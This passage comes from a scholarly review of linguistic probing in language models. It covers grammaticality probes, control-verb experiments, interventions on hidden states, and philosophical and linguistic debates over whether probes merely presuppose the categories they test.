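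The probe seems to measure something other than probability. Li and Kim trained versions of it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had relied on probability, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes trained on one type of error also often worked on others, though less accurately.

Li and Kim also tested for signals that appear too early. They trained probes on the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect, and found no signal. On the word that causes the error, probes succeeded in all 25 models. The probes were not fully specific to grammar, however. On average, about 11% of them carried over to contrasts in plausibility, truth and similar properties, compared with 56% for other grammatical contrasts.

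Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used no linguists' judgements in training. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the damaged sentences from the originals, using hidden states from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

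This probe did better than probabilities on three English collections of grammatical judgements. It did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is what one would expect if it responds mainly to grammar. It also worked in other languages, although its training data were English. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, measured by how often a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one:

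| Language | Probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 66% | 83% |
| Dutch | 63% | 73% |
| Italian | 56% | 70% |
| Russian | 47% | 65% |
| Japanese | 59% | 70% |
| Chinese | 58% | 67% |

The same model gave mixed results on minimal pairs. In Dutch, its probabilities were right 86% of the time and the probe 84%, but in Chinese its probabilities were right 62% of the time and the probe 75%. Comparing near-identical sentences removes much of what makes probability a poor measure of grammaticality, which may explain the Dutch result but not the Chinese one.

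Wang and colleagues labelled sentences without using parts of speech or trees. They assumed only that printed sentences are mostly grammatical and damaged ones mostly are not. The probe also recognised the much subtler errors in BLiMP, which suggests that it had learned more than how to detect scrambled text. This is good evidence, independent of any particular grammatical formalism, that the models' hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

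Finding this separation doesn't show that the models use it to choose words. A left-to-right model has already assigned probabilities to the sentence's words by the time it produces a hidden state for the final full stop. The grammaticality signal in that state could influence what comes next, or it could be a by-product of earlier computations.

### Syntax that does not reach the answer

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, September 2026) looks for information that is present in a model's hidden states but missing from its answers. It uses sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. A model that always chose the nearest noun would be right with "told" and wrong with "promised".

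They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German and made three measurements on seven models. They asked each model who would leave, in two question formats. They also applied the model's output weights to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which name scored higher. Finally, they trained linear probes to identify the right person and reported the best result over all layers and several combinations of words.

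| Model | Answers | Output weights, best layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, instruction-tuned | 51% | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, base | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 56% | 60% | 60% |

The gap was largest for the small Qwen3 model on sentences with "promised", where the model answered 25% of the direct questions correctly and a probe reached 90% accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who will leave but tend to use a shortcut when they answer.

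Two of Lu and colleagues' own checks weaken this conclusion. The first tests whether the probe has simply memorised that "promised" goes with the first name. They trained the probe without any sentences containing a given verb, then tested it on those sentences. For "promised"-type sentences, only the probe on the 14-billion-parameter model passed. The probes on the six smaller models depended heavily on which verb was in the sentence, so their accuracy is not good evidence that those models encode the relation.

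The other check is of the model's answers. In one question format, the 14-billion-parameter model chose between two descriptions labelled A and B, and was right for only 58% of the "promised"-type items. But in two formats where Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, it was right for 94 and 96%. Across formats, its accuracy on these items ranged from 50 to 96%. So the model in which the probe clearly works can also usually give the right answer. It still does worse in some formats than it can, but that gap is much less striking than the headline result.

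Lu and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the small Qwen3 model's hidden states, at up to five times the strength of normal variation. This corrected none of the 18 wrong answers they tested and made none of the 14 correct ones wrong. The probe for this model relies on particular verbs, so its direction may not represent who will leave.

Replacing whole hidden states had more effect. Lu and colleagues copied in states from other items of the same type. For "promised"-type questions, states from items with correct answers repaired more answers than states from items with wrong ones, by 37 percentage points at layer 26, whereas the probe had worked best at around layer 16. The 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar delay of ten layers, with a smaller effect of 19 points. In two base models, which had no instruction tuning, the most effective layer was at or near the probe's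 best layer. The layer where a probe reads a property most easily may therefore not be the one where the property affects the answer. However, 48 items and four models are limited evidence for a claim about instruction tuning.

### What interventions can say about categories

Interventions answer one of the critics' objections to probing. If removing a number direction changes "are" to "is" and removing random directions does not, the direction is not just a pattern the probe imposed on the vectors. Researchers could also use this test to compare formalisms, for example by removing directions learned from UD labels and from SUD labels and seeing which removal harms agreement more. The result would depend on the model's behaviour as well as on the labels.

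However, researchers use labels to choose the direction, and a badly chosen label can pass the test. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for subjects and past tense, and uses them separately. A probe for the invented tag, which marks nouns that are the subject of a past-tense verb, would find a mixture of the two, $w = (0.71, 0.71)$. Removing $w$ from a past-tense subject's hidden state of (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), so the model loses both kinds of information. Its predictions would probably change, although it never used the invented tag as a category.

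The outcome researchers measure also limits what they can conclude. Chen and Chin, for example, measured how swapping verbs affected probe distances, but not how it affected the words the model predicts.

Solinsky and Pakhomov's method relied less on labels than a probe does, because their autoencoder learned its features without them. This let them find separate plural features for people and for objects without specifying that division in advance. But they selected features by comparing singular and plural sentences. If Pythia's choice of verb also depended on some property of nouns that is unrelated to number and that no grammarian has named, these comparisons would not have revealed it.

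## The argument that probing presupposes its categories, and the replies

Even when researchers change a model's hidden states, they usually start from a contrast that grammarians have already named, such as singular and plural. Critics have built a general argument on this dependence:

1. Researchers fix the labels before they examine the model.
2. If vectors contain enough information to predict text, a probe can use them to predict many different sets of labels.
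3. A probe's success therefore shows that its labels are predictable from the vectors, but not that the model organises language by those labels.

Buder-Gröndahl writes that for a model to represent a linguistic structure, the labels would also have to "somehow capture its internal architecture on a high level of abstraction", and he thinks this is missing.

### Testing the argument

In nearly all probing, researchers choose the labels first. Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, recommend that researchers prefer methods that do not "presuppose specific syntactic representations" if other things are equal. Conclusions from methods that do presuppose a representation hold only if that representation is correct. But they do not want to ban such methods, which can give results that others cannot. Some probes also assume much less than others. For example, the grammaticality probe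 trained on damaged sentences needed no parts of speech or trees.

A probe can predict many sets of labels, including arbitrary ones. For example, we can pick a random direction $w$ in BERT's 768-dimensional space and tag each word "A" if its vector $h$ satisfies $w \cdot h > 0$ and "B" otherwise. A linear probe can learn these tags and predict them almost perfectly in new sentences, because they are a simple function of the vectors. There are infinitely many such directions, and nobody would conclude that BERT has the categories A and B.

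However, a probe cannot predict just any labels. If a researcher tosses a coin to tag each word in a text, the probe will be right only half the time on new sentences. Even its ability to memorise the training words is limited. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions with no special alignment, the number of ways in which a flat boundary can split them into two groups is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

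A linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors can fit every possible two-way tagging of 769 words and half of the possible taggings of 1,538 words. For 10,000 words, the share is practically zero. Annotators choose their tags without looking at BERT's vectors, so it is informative that a linear probe can predict those tags in new text.

Linguists define parts of speech partly by where words occur (nouns can follow "the", for example), and language models learn from the same kind of evidence. Millière traces the idea behind this to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in 1954 that words in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Vectors trained on contexts also reflect grammar. In word2vec, the step from "walk" to "walked" is roughly parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". We would therefore expect a good text predictor's vectors to separate nouns from verbs, whether or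 not the model uses those classes as such.

The argument depends on whether a probe can predict labels that the model does not use to organise language. Kulmizev and Nivre describe a 2021 experiment that suggests it can. In it, Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text with scrambled word order, and a probe could still recover dependency trees from the vectors with considerable accuracy. This worked even for a baseline trained on randomly drawn words, which have no sentence structure to learn. The probe must have relied on something other than learned syntax, such as which words tend to be linked.

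The argument therefore shows that a high score doesn't prove that a model has the annotators' categories, though the score could still be evidence that it does.

### What "knowing syntax" would mean

Part of the disagreement comes from unclear claims. Kulmizev and Nivre compare two groups of researchers who found that models often give the same answer about a text after its words are reordered. Sinha and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the models do not yet "know syntax" in a human-like way. Pham and colleagues instead blamed the test, which they thought a model could pass without using syntax.

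Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish syntactic structure from the devices that languages use to signal it, which they call coding properties. "The dog chased the cat from the room" has roughly the same structure as its Finnish translation, with a subject, an object and a phrase for the place. English marks the subject and object mainly by word order, while Finnish uses case endings. A model that always chooses the right verb form is therefore sensitive to one coding property, agreement. A model that ignores word order may still use other signals, just as English speakers can work out who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog" because "chases" is singular.

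They also distinguish whether a model does learn some part of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to, which studies often conflate. A single valid positive result shows that a model can learn it, but no number of negative results can prove that it cannot. Whether a model needs to learn it is the hardest question. Glavaš and Vulić, for example, trained BERT and RoBERTa as parsers and then on language-understanding tasks, and found hardly any benefit. This would suggest that syntax is unnecessary for those tasks only if the models had learned syntax and their answers depended on it.

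At best, a probe's score shows what a model does learn, and an average score can hide failures on particular constructions. Kulmizev and Nivre point to a 2009 study by Rimell and colleagues in which parsers with respectable overall scores had close to zero accuracy on certain long-distance constructions. These constructions are rare in ordinary text but important for a claim about hierarchical structure. "Knowing syntax" is therefore not a single quantity that a treebank score can measure.

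Their criticism is milder than Buder-Gröndahl's. They accept that sentences have hierarchical structure but object to treating one notation for that structure as if it were data. They are cautiously optimistic about probing and suggest combining it with minimal pairs so that both methods test the same phenomenon.

### When the claim is trivially true or false

The word "represent" raises a similar problem. Buder-Gröndahl argues in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that the claim that these models represent linguistic structures is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others. A version worth testing has to fall between these extremes, and he finds it harder than expected to specify one.

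"BERT represents nouns" could mean only that BERT's vectors contain the information needed to identify nouns. In that sense, by Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information, even a network with random weights represents nouns. The claim could also mean that BERT stores a symbol for "noun" and attaches it to words, as a traditional parser does. That is false, and no experiment is needed to show it, because a transformer has only vectors and weights.

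Machine-learning researchers call any hidden state a "representation", which makes it easy to confuse different senses of the word. Philosophers also ask what a language model as a whole represents, as a climate model represents the climate. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that it represents a class of appropriate texts defined by its makers, and rejects the view that it represents the structure of natural languages. What the whole model represents is a separate question from whether a particular hidden state represents a noun.

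### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a middle ground, using conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A component of a model represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** its states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
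- **Misrepresentation:** a state can get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT's states can represent parts of speech, sometimes incorrectly.

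An ordinary part-of-speech probe tests the information criterion. To test the use criterion, a researcher removes the information that distinguishes nouns from verbs and checks whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test the misrepresentation criterion, the researcher finds a sentence in which the probe labels a noun as a verb, changes the hidden state so that the probe labels the noun correctly, and checks whether BERT's answer improves.

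For a linear probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and a boundary at zero, a simple way to make this change is to reflect the hidden state across the boundary:

$$h' = h - 2(w \cdot h)\,w$$

Suppose positive scores mean "noun", $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the state for "waltzes" is $(-1, -0.5)$. Its score is −1, so the probe labels it a verb. The reflected state is $(0.2, 1.1)$, with a score of 1. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the researcher's explanation gains support. It would gain more if reflecting the state for "waltzes" in "She waltzes across the room", where the word is a verb, made BERT reject that sentence.

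These tests go well beyond accuracy, but they still need labels. Harding assumes that each input has a true distribution over the labels. Unlike the usual training labels, this allows "fun" to be half noun and half adjective, but someone still has to decide on the distribution. Even the annotators' guidelines have no firm answer for Swedish *började* ("began"), so it's unclear what would count as a mistake.

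A later version of Harding's paper ties mistakes more closely to the model's behaviour. A state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the model to treat a word as having a property it lacks, which usually harms performance. If treating *började* as an auxiliary rather than a main verb made no difference to BERT's predictions, there would be little reason to say that BERT misrepresents the word. Applied this way, the criteria could help identify which of the annotators' distinctions affect a model's predictions.

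The tests of information and use do not pick out a single set of categories, however. The invented tag for subjects of past-tense verbs could pass both tests even if the model uses only the two categories it combines, subject and past tense. A researcher would have to compare the tag with those two categories to discover this.

### Tacit knowledge of a category

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the concept of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaving as the rule describes, but the rule need not be written down, as it is in an old expert system. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, the network must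 contain a structure that the rule describes and that causes its answers.

Davies set three constraints, which he called semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Roughly, the system's inputs and outputs must have a meaningful description, the cases a rule covers must have a common cause inside the system, and the internal states must share some feature that triggers this cause. "Syntactic" here refers to the form of the internal states, not to grammar.

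Davies thought that neural networks could not meet these constraints. Budding argues that transformers can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. Budding mainly discusses factual knowledge. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored information to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's answers to related questions, such as one about walking to the tower, then also fitted the new location.

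The same standard applies to parts of speech. A model could follow the rule that nouns can come after "the" by learning a separate association for each noun, such as "keys" or "cabinet". It would then conform to the rule without tacit knowledge of it. Tacit knowledge would require one mechanism that works for many nouns, so that changing it affects the predictions for all of them, including rare ones. A probe could be accurate in either case, because a weighted sum can combine many word-specific signals into one score for "noun".

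This standard helps answer the presupposition argument because the model's structure, rather than the annotators, determines how general a category is. For instance, Pythia's separate plural features for people and for objects may reflect several narrow rules where a grammarian would use one. However, researchers still have to propose a rule before they can test it.

In accounts of representation based on structural correspondence, relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among the things it represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines what such an account would require for models to represent the world outside language. For syntax trees, the structural probe tests for this kind of correspondence between vector distances and tree distances. But the same vectors match UD and SUD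 trees almost equally well, so correspondence alone would not determine which tree a model represents.

### Linguists who question the labels

Some linguists dispute an assumption often made in these debates, that the labels are at least correct for people. Haspelmath (2007), in *Pre-established categories don't exist*, writes that linguists and children learning a language have to work out categories such as "adjective" and "subject" for themselves. Existing proposals for a ready-made list rely heavily on Latin and English grammar, so he recommends describing each language with its own categories. He also writes that comparisons across languages are not converging on a small set of categories that might be innate.

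Linguists disagree about whether Mandarin words for properties such as "tall" are adjectives or verbs. An annotator tagging a treebank with UD's parts of speech has to choose anyway, and a probe trained on that treebank learns from the choice. In *On categorization*, LaPolla (2016) argues that linguists should work from natural data and avoid abstractions that ignore the facts of individual languages.

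Bohnemeyer (2020), in *The challenges and promises of (semantic) typology*, calls this position "categorical particularism" and asks how linguists can compare languages if every category belongs to only one of them. Haspelmath (2023), in *Language structures are unique but comparative grammar is nevertheless useful*, answers that linguists should compare types of expressions or meanings, using the same criteria for every language. This avoids what he calls "diagnostic-fishing", in which linguists pick whichever tests give them the category they want. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, challenges the idea that concepts for comparing languages differ in kind from other categories.

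If Haspelmath is right, UD's "noun" can be a useful tool for comparing languages without being a category in any speaker's mind or in BERT. A low probing score would then not necessarily mean that the model is at fault. Success across languages would not prove that the model has universal categories either, because UD's designers made the trees as similar across languages as they could.

The dispute matters less for claims about a single language. A linguist can justify a class of English nouns from English alone, for example by showing that its members occur after "the" and take plural endings. Researchers can then probe for that class without assuming that Mandarin has the same one.

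### Three replies

The most direct reply is that probes can fail, which would be impossible if probing merely returned its own assumptions. Musil could not train a part-of-speech probe on vectors from a network that classified film reviews. The structural probe, when given only vectors without context, did worse than a baseline that simply links each word to the next.

This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but a test that can fail may still provide little evidence when it succeeds. What matters is how likely success would be if the model did not organise words by the labels. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and compares an ordinary probe with a label-free method that might find the same class. The probabilities below are invented:

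| Test | Chance of success if the model uses the class | Chance of success if it only encodes related information | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Label-free method | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

With a starting belief of 50%, the belief after success is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two, for example $99/(99+90) = 52\%$. The ordinary probe's success changes the researcher's belief very little, but its failure changes it a lot. For the label-free method, success is more informative than failure. In practice, a probe's failure is weaker evidence than these numbers would make it, because the probe may be too simple or the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer.

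Another reply is that all measurement uses concepts chosen in advance. Nobody objects to a thermometer because its maker already had the concept of temperature. Haspelmath (2007), in *Are categories universal?*, accepts that speakers and linguists both need categories, but denies that Latin, English or the latest theory must provide the right ones. Likewise, critics can't reasonably demand that probing use no categories, but they can ask why researchers chose UD's.

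The comparison with a thermometer also suggests testing whether a finding holds when the labels change. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not which of two rooms is warmer. Some probing results are similarly stable. For example, probes recover dependency trees fairly well under both UD and SUD. Other results depend on the scheme, such as which layers matter most for the verb when a probe predicts semantic roles. A finding that holds under different schemes is more likely to be about the model.

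But converting between grammatical frameworks is less exact than converting between temperature scales. Kulmizev and Nivre point out that it usually relies on rules of thumb and loses information. Even a result that holds under two schemes may depend on an assumption they share. UD and SUD, for instance, both give each sentence a single tree.

Finally, a question can presuppose a category without determining the answer. Kennedy's probes learned from UD-style trees, yet they distinguished "wanted" from "seemed" in sentences with the same tree. Chi and colleagues also started with annotators' trees and found separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun, a difference those trees do not contain.

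This is the most convincing of the replies, because it shows that researchers can use a scheme to find gaps in it. This works only if they look beyond the overall score, since a researcher who reported only UUAS would have missed both results.

### Categories that nobody has thought to test

A critic can still object that testing one set of labels does not reveal another set that fits the model better. Suppose BERT sorts words by an unnamed property that nearly all nouns and a few verbs have. A part-of-speech probe might be right 95% of the time, and the remaining errors would look like noise. If the probe failed, the researcher would learn that the noun label does not fit, but not what to try instead. Adding more standard labels might not help, since they all come from the same tradition.

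To look for what their categories miss, researchers can use an encoding probe, which shows how much of a hidden state the known linguistic features leave unexplained. This can suggest that there is something else to find, but not what it is. Sparse autoencoders can supply candidates. Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that they may identify millions of features, which researchers can also use to change a model's behaviour.

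People still have to recognise what a feature or cluster responds to. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could not do so for some of BERT's clusters. Budding also allows for structures that guide a system's behaviour but have no meaningful description, even in principle. Researchers could still measure the effects of such a structure, but no label for it would be right.

A model might also not use separate categories. Grindrod defends a holistic view of how language models capture meaning, in which meaning depends on how close each word is to the others. If something similar were true of grammar, "noun" would describe a region where many words lie close together, and the annotators would have chosen its boundary. A probe could find a good boundary whether or not the model uses separate categories.

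Buder-Gröndahl concludes from his work on BERT that researchers need to explain language models "in their own terms". The aim is sensible, but his own experiment shows how hard it is to achieve. He described the trees by comparing them with UD, and had no other vocabulary for the links that no grammar would predict.

Tests in other fields also miss categories they were not designed to detect. A chemist who tests water for lead learns nothing about a poison that nobody has identified, but the result for lead still stands. Likewise, the objection defeats the claim that a standard grammar describes everything in a model's treatment of sentences, but not the narrower claim that the model uses a particular distinction, if an intervention supports it.

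### Where the objection is strongest

How serious the objection is depends on whether it concerns choosing a category, measuring with it or interpreting the result.

Critics are right that convenience and tradition play a large part in which labels researchers choose. But researchers can try other labels, and an unsuitable choice need not mislead anyone if they say that their result is about the labels they used.

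The objection is weakest against the measurement itself. Once the labels are fixed, the score depends on what is in the vectors, and controls can show how much of it comes from memorised words or other shortcuts. The labels limit the possible outcomes, but the researcher cannot decide in advance which one occurs.

It is strongest when researchers interpret a score, because they often move from a modest claim to a much bolder one without new evidence. For nouns, the claims might be:

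| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A probe can identify nouns from BERT's vectors | Accuracy on new sentences, compared with suitable baselines |
| BERT uses information that distinguishes nouns from other words | Removing that information changes BERT's predictions more than removing other information does |
| BERT treats nouns as a class | The same mechanism affects predictions for many different nouns, including rare ones |
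| BERT has this class rather than a similar one | An experiment in which the two classes lead to different predictions |

A part-of-speech probe supports only the claim in the first row. The claim in the last row requires a direct comparison of categories, which researchers rarely make. For example, UD separates pronouns from nouns, while some English grammars treat pronouns as a kind of noun. Researchers could find a mechanism that makes BERT predict a verb after a common noun, and then test whether changing it has the same effect after "she" or "they". The same effect would favour the broader class, while an effect only after nouns would favour UD's division. A tagging probe would probably score well in either case.
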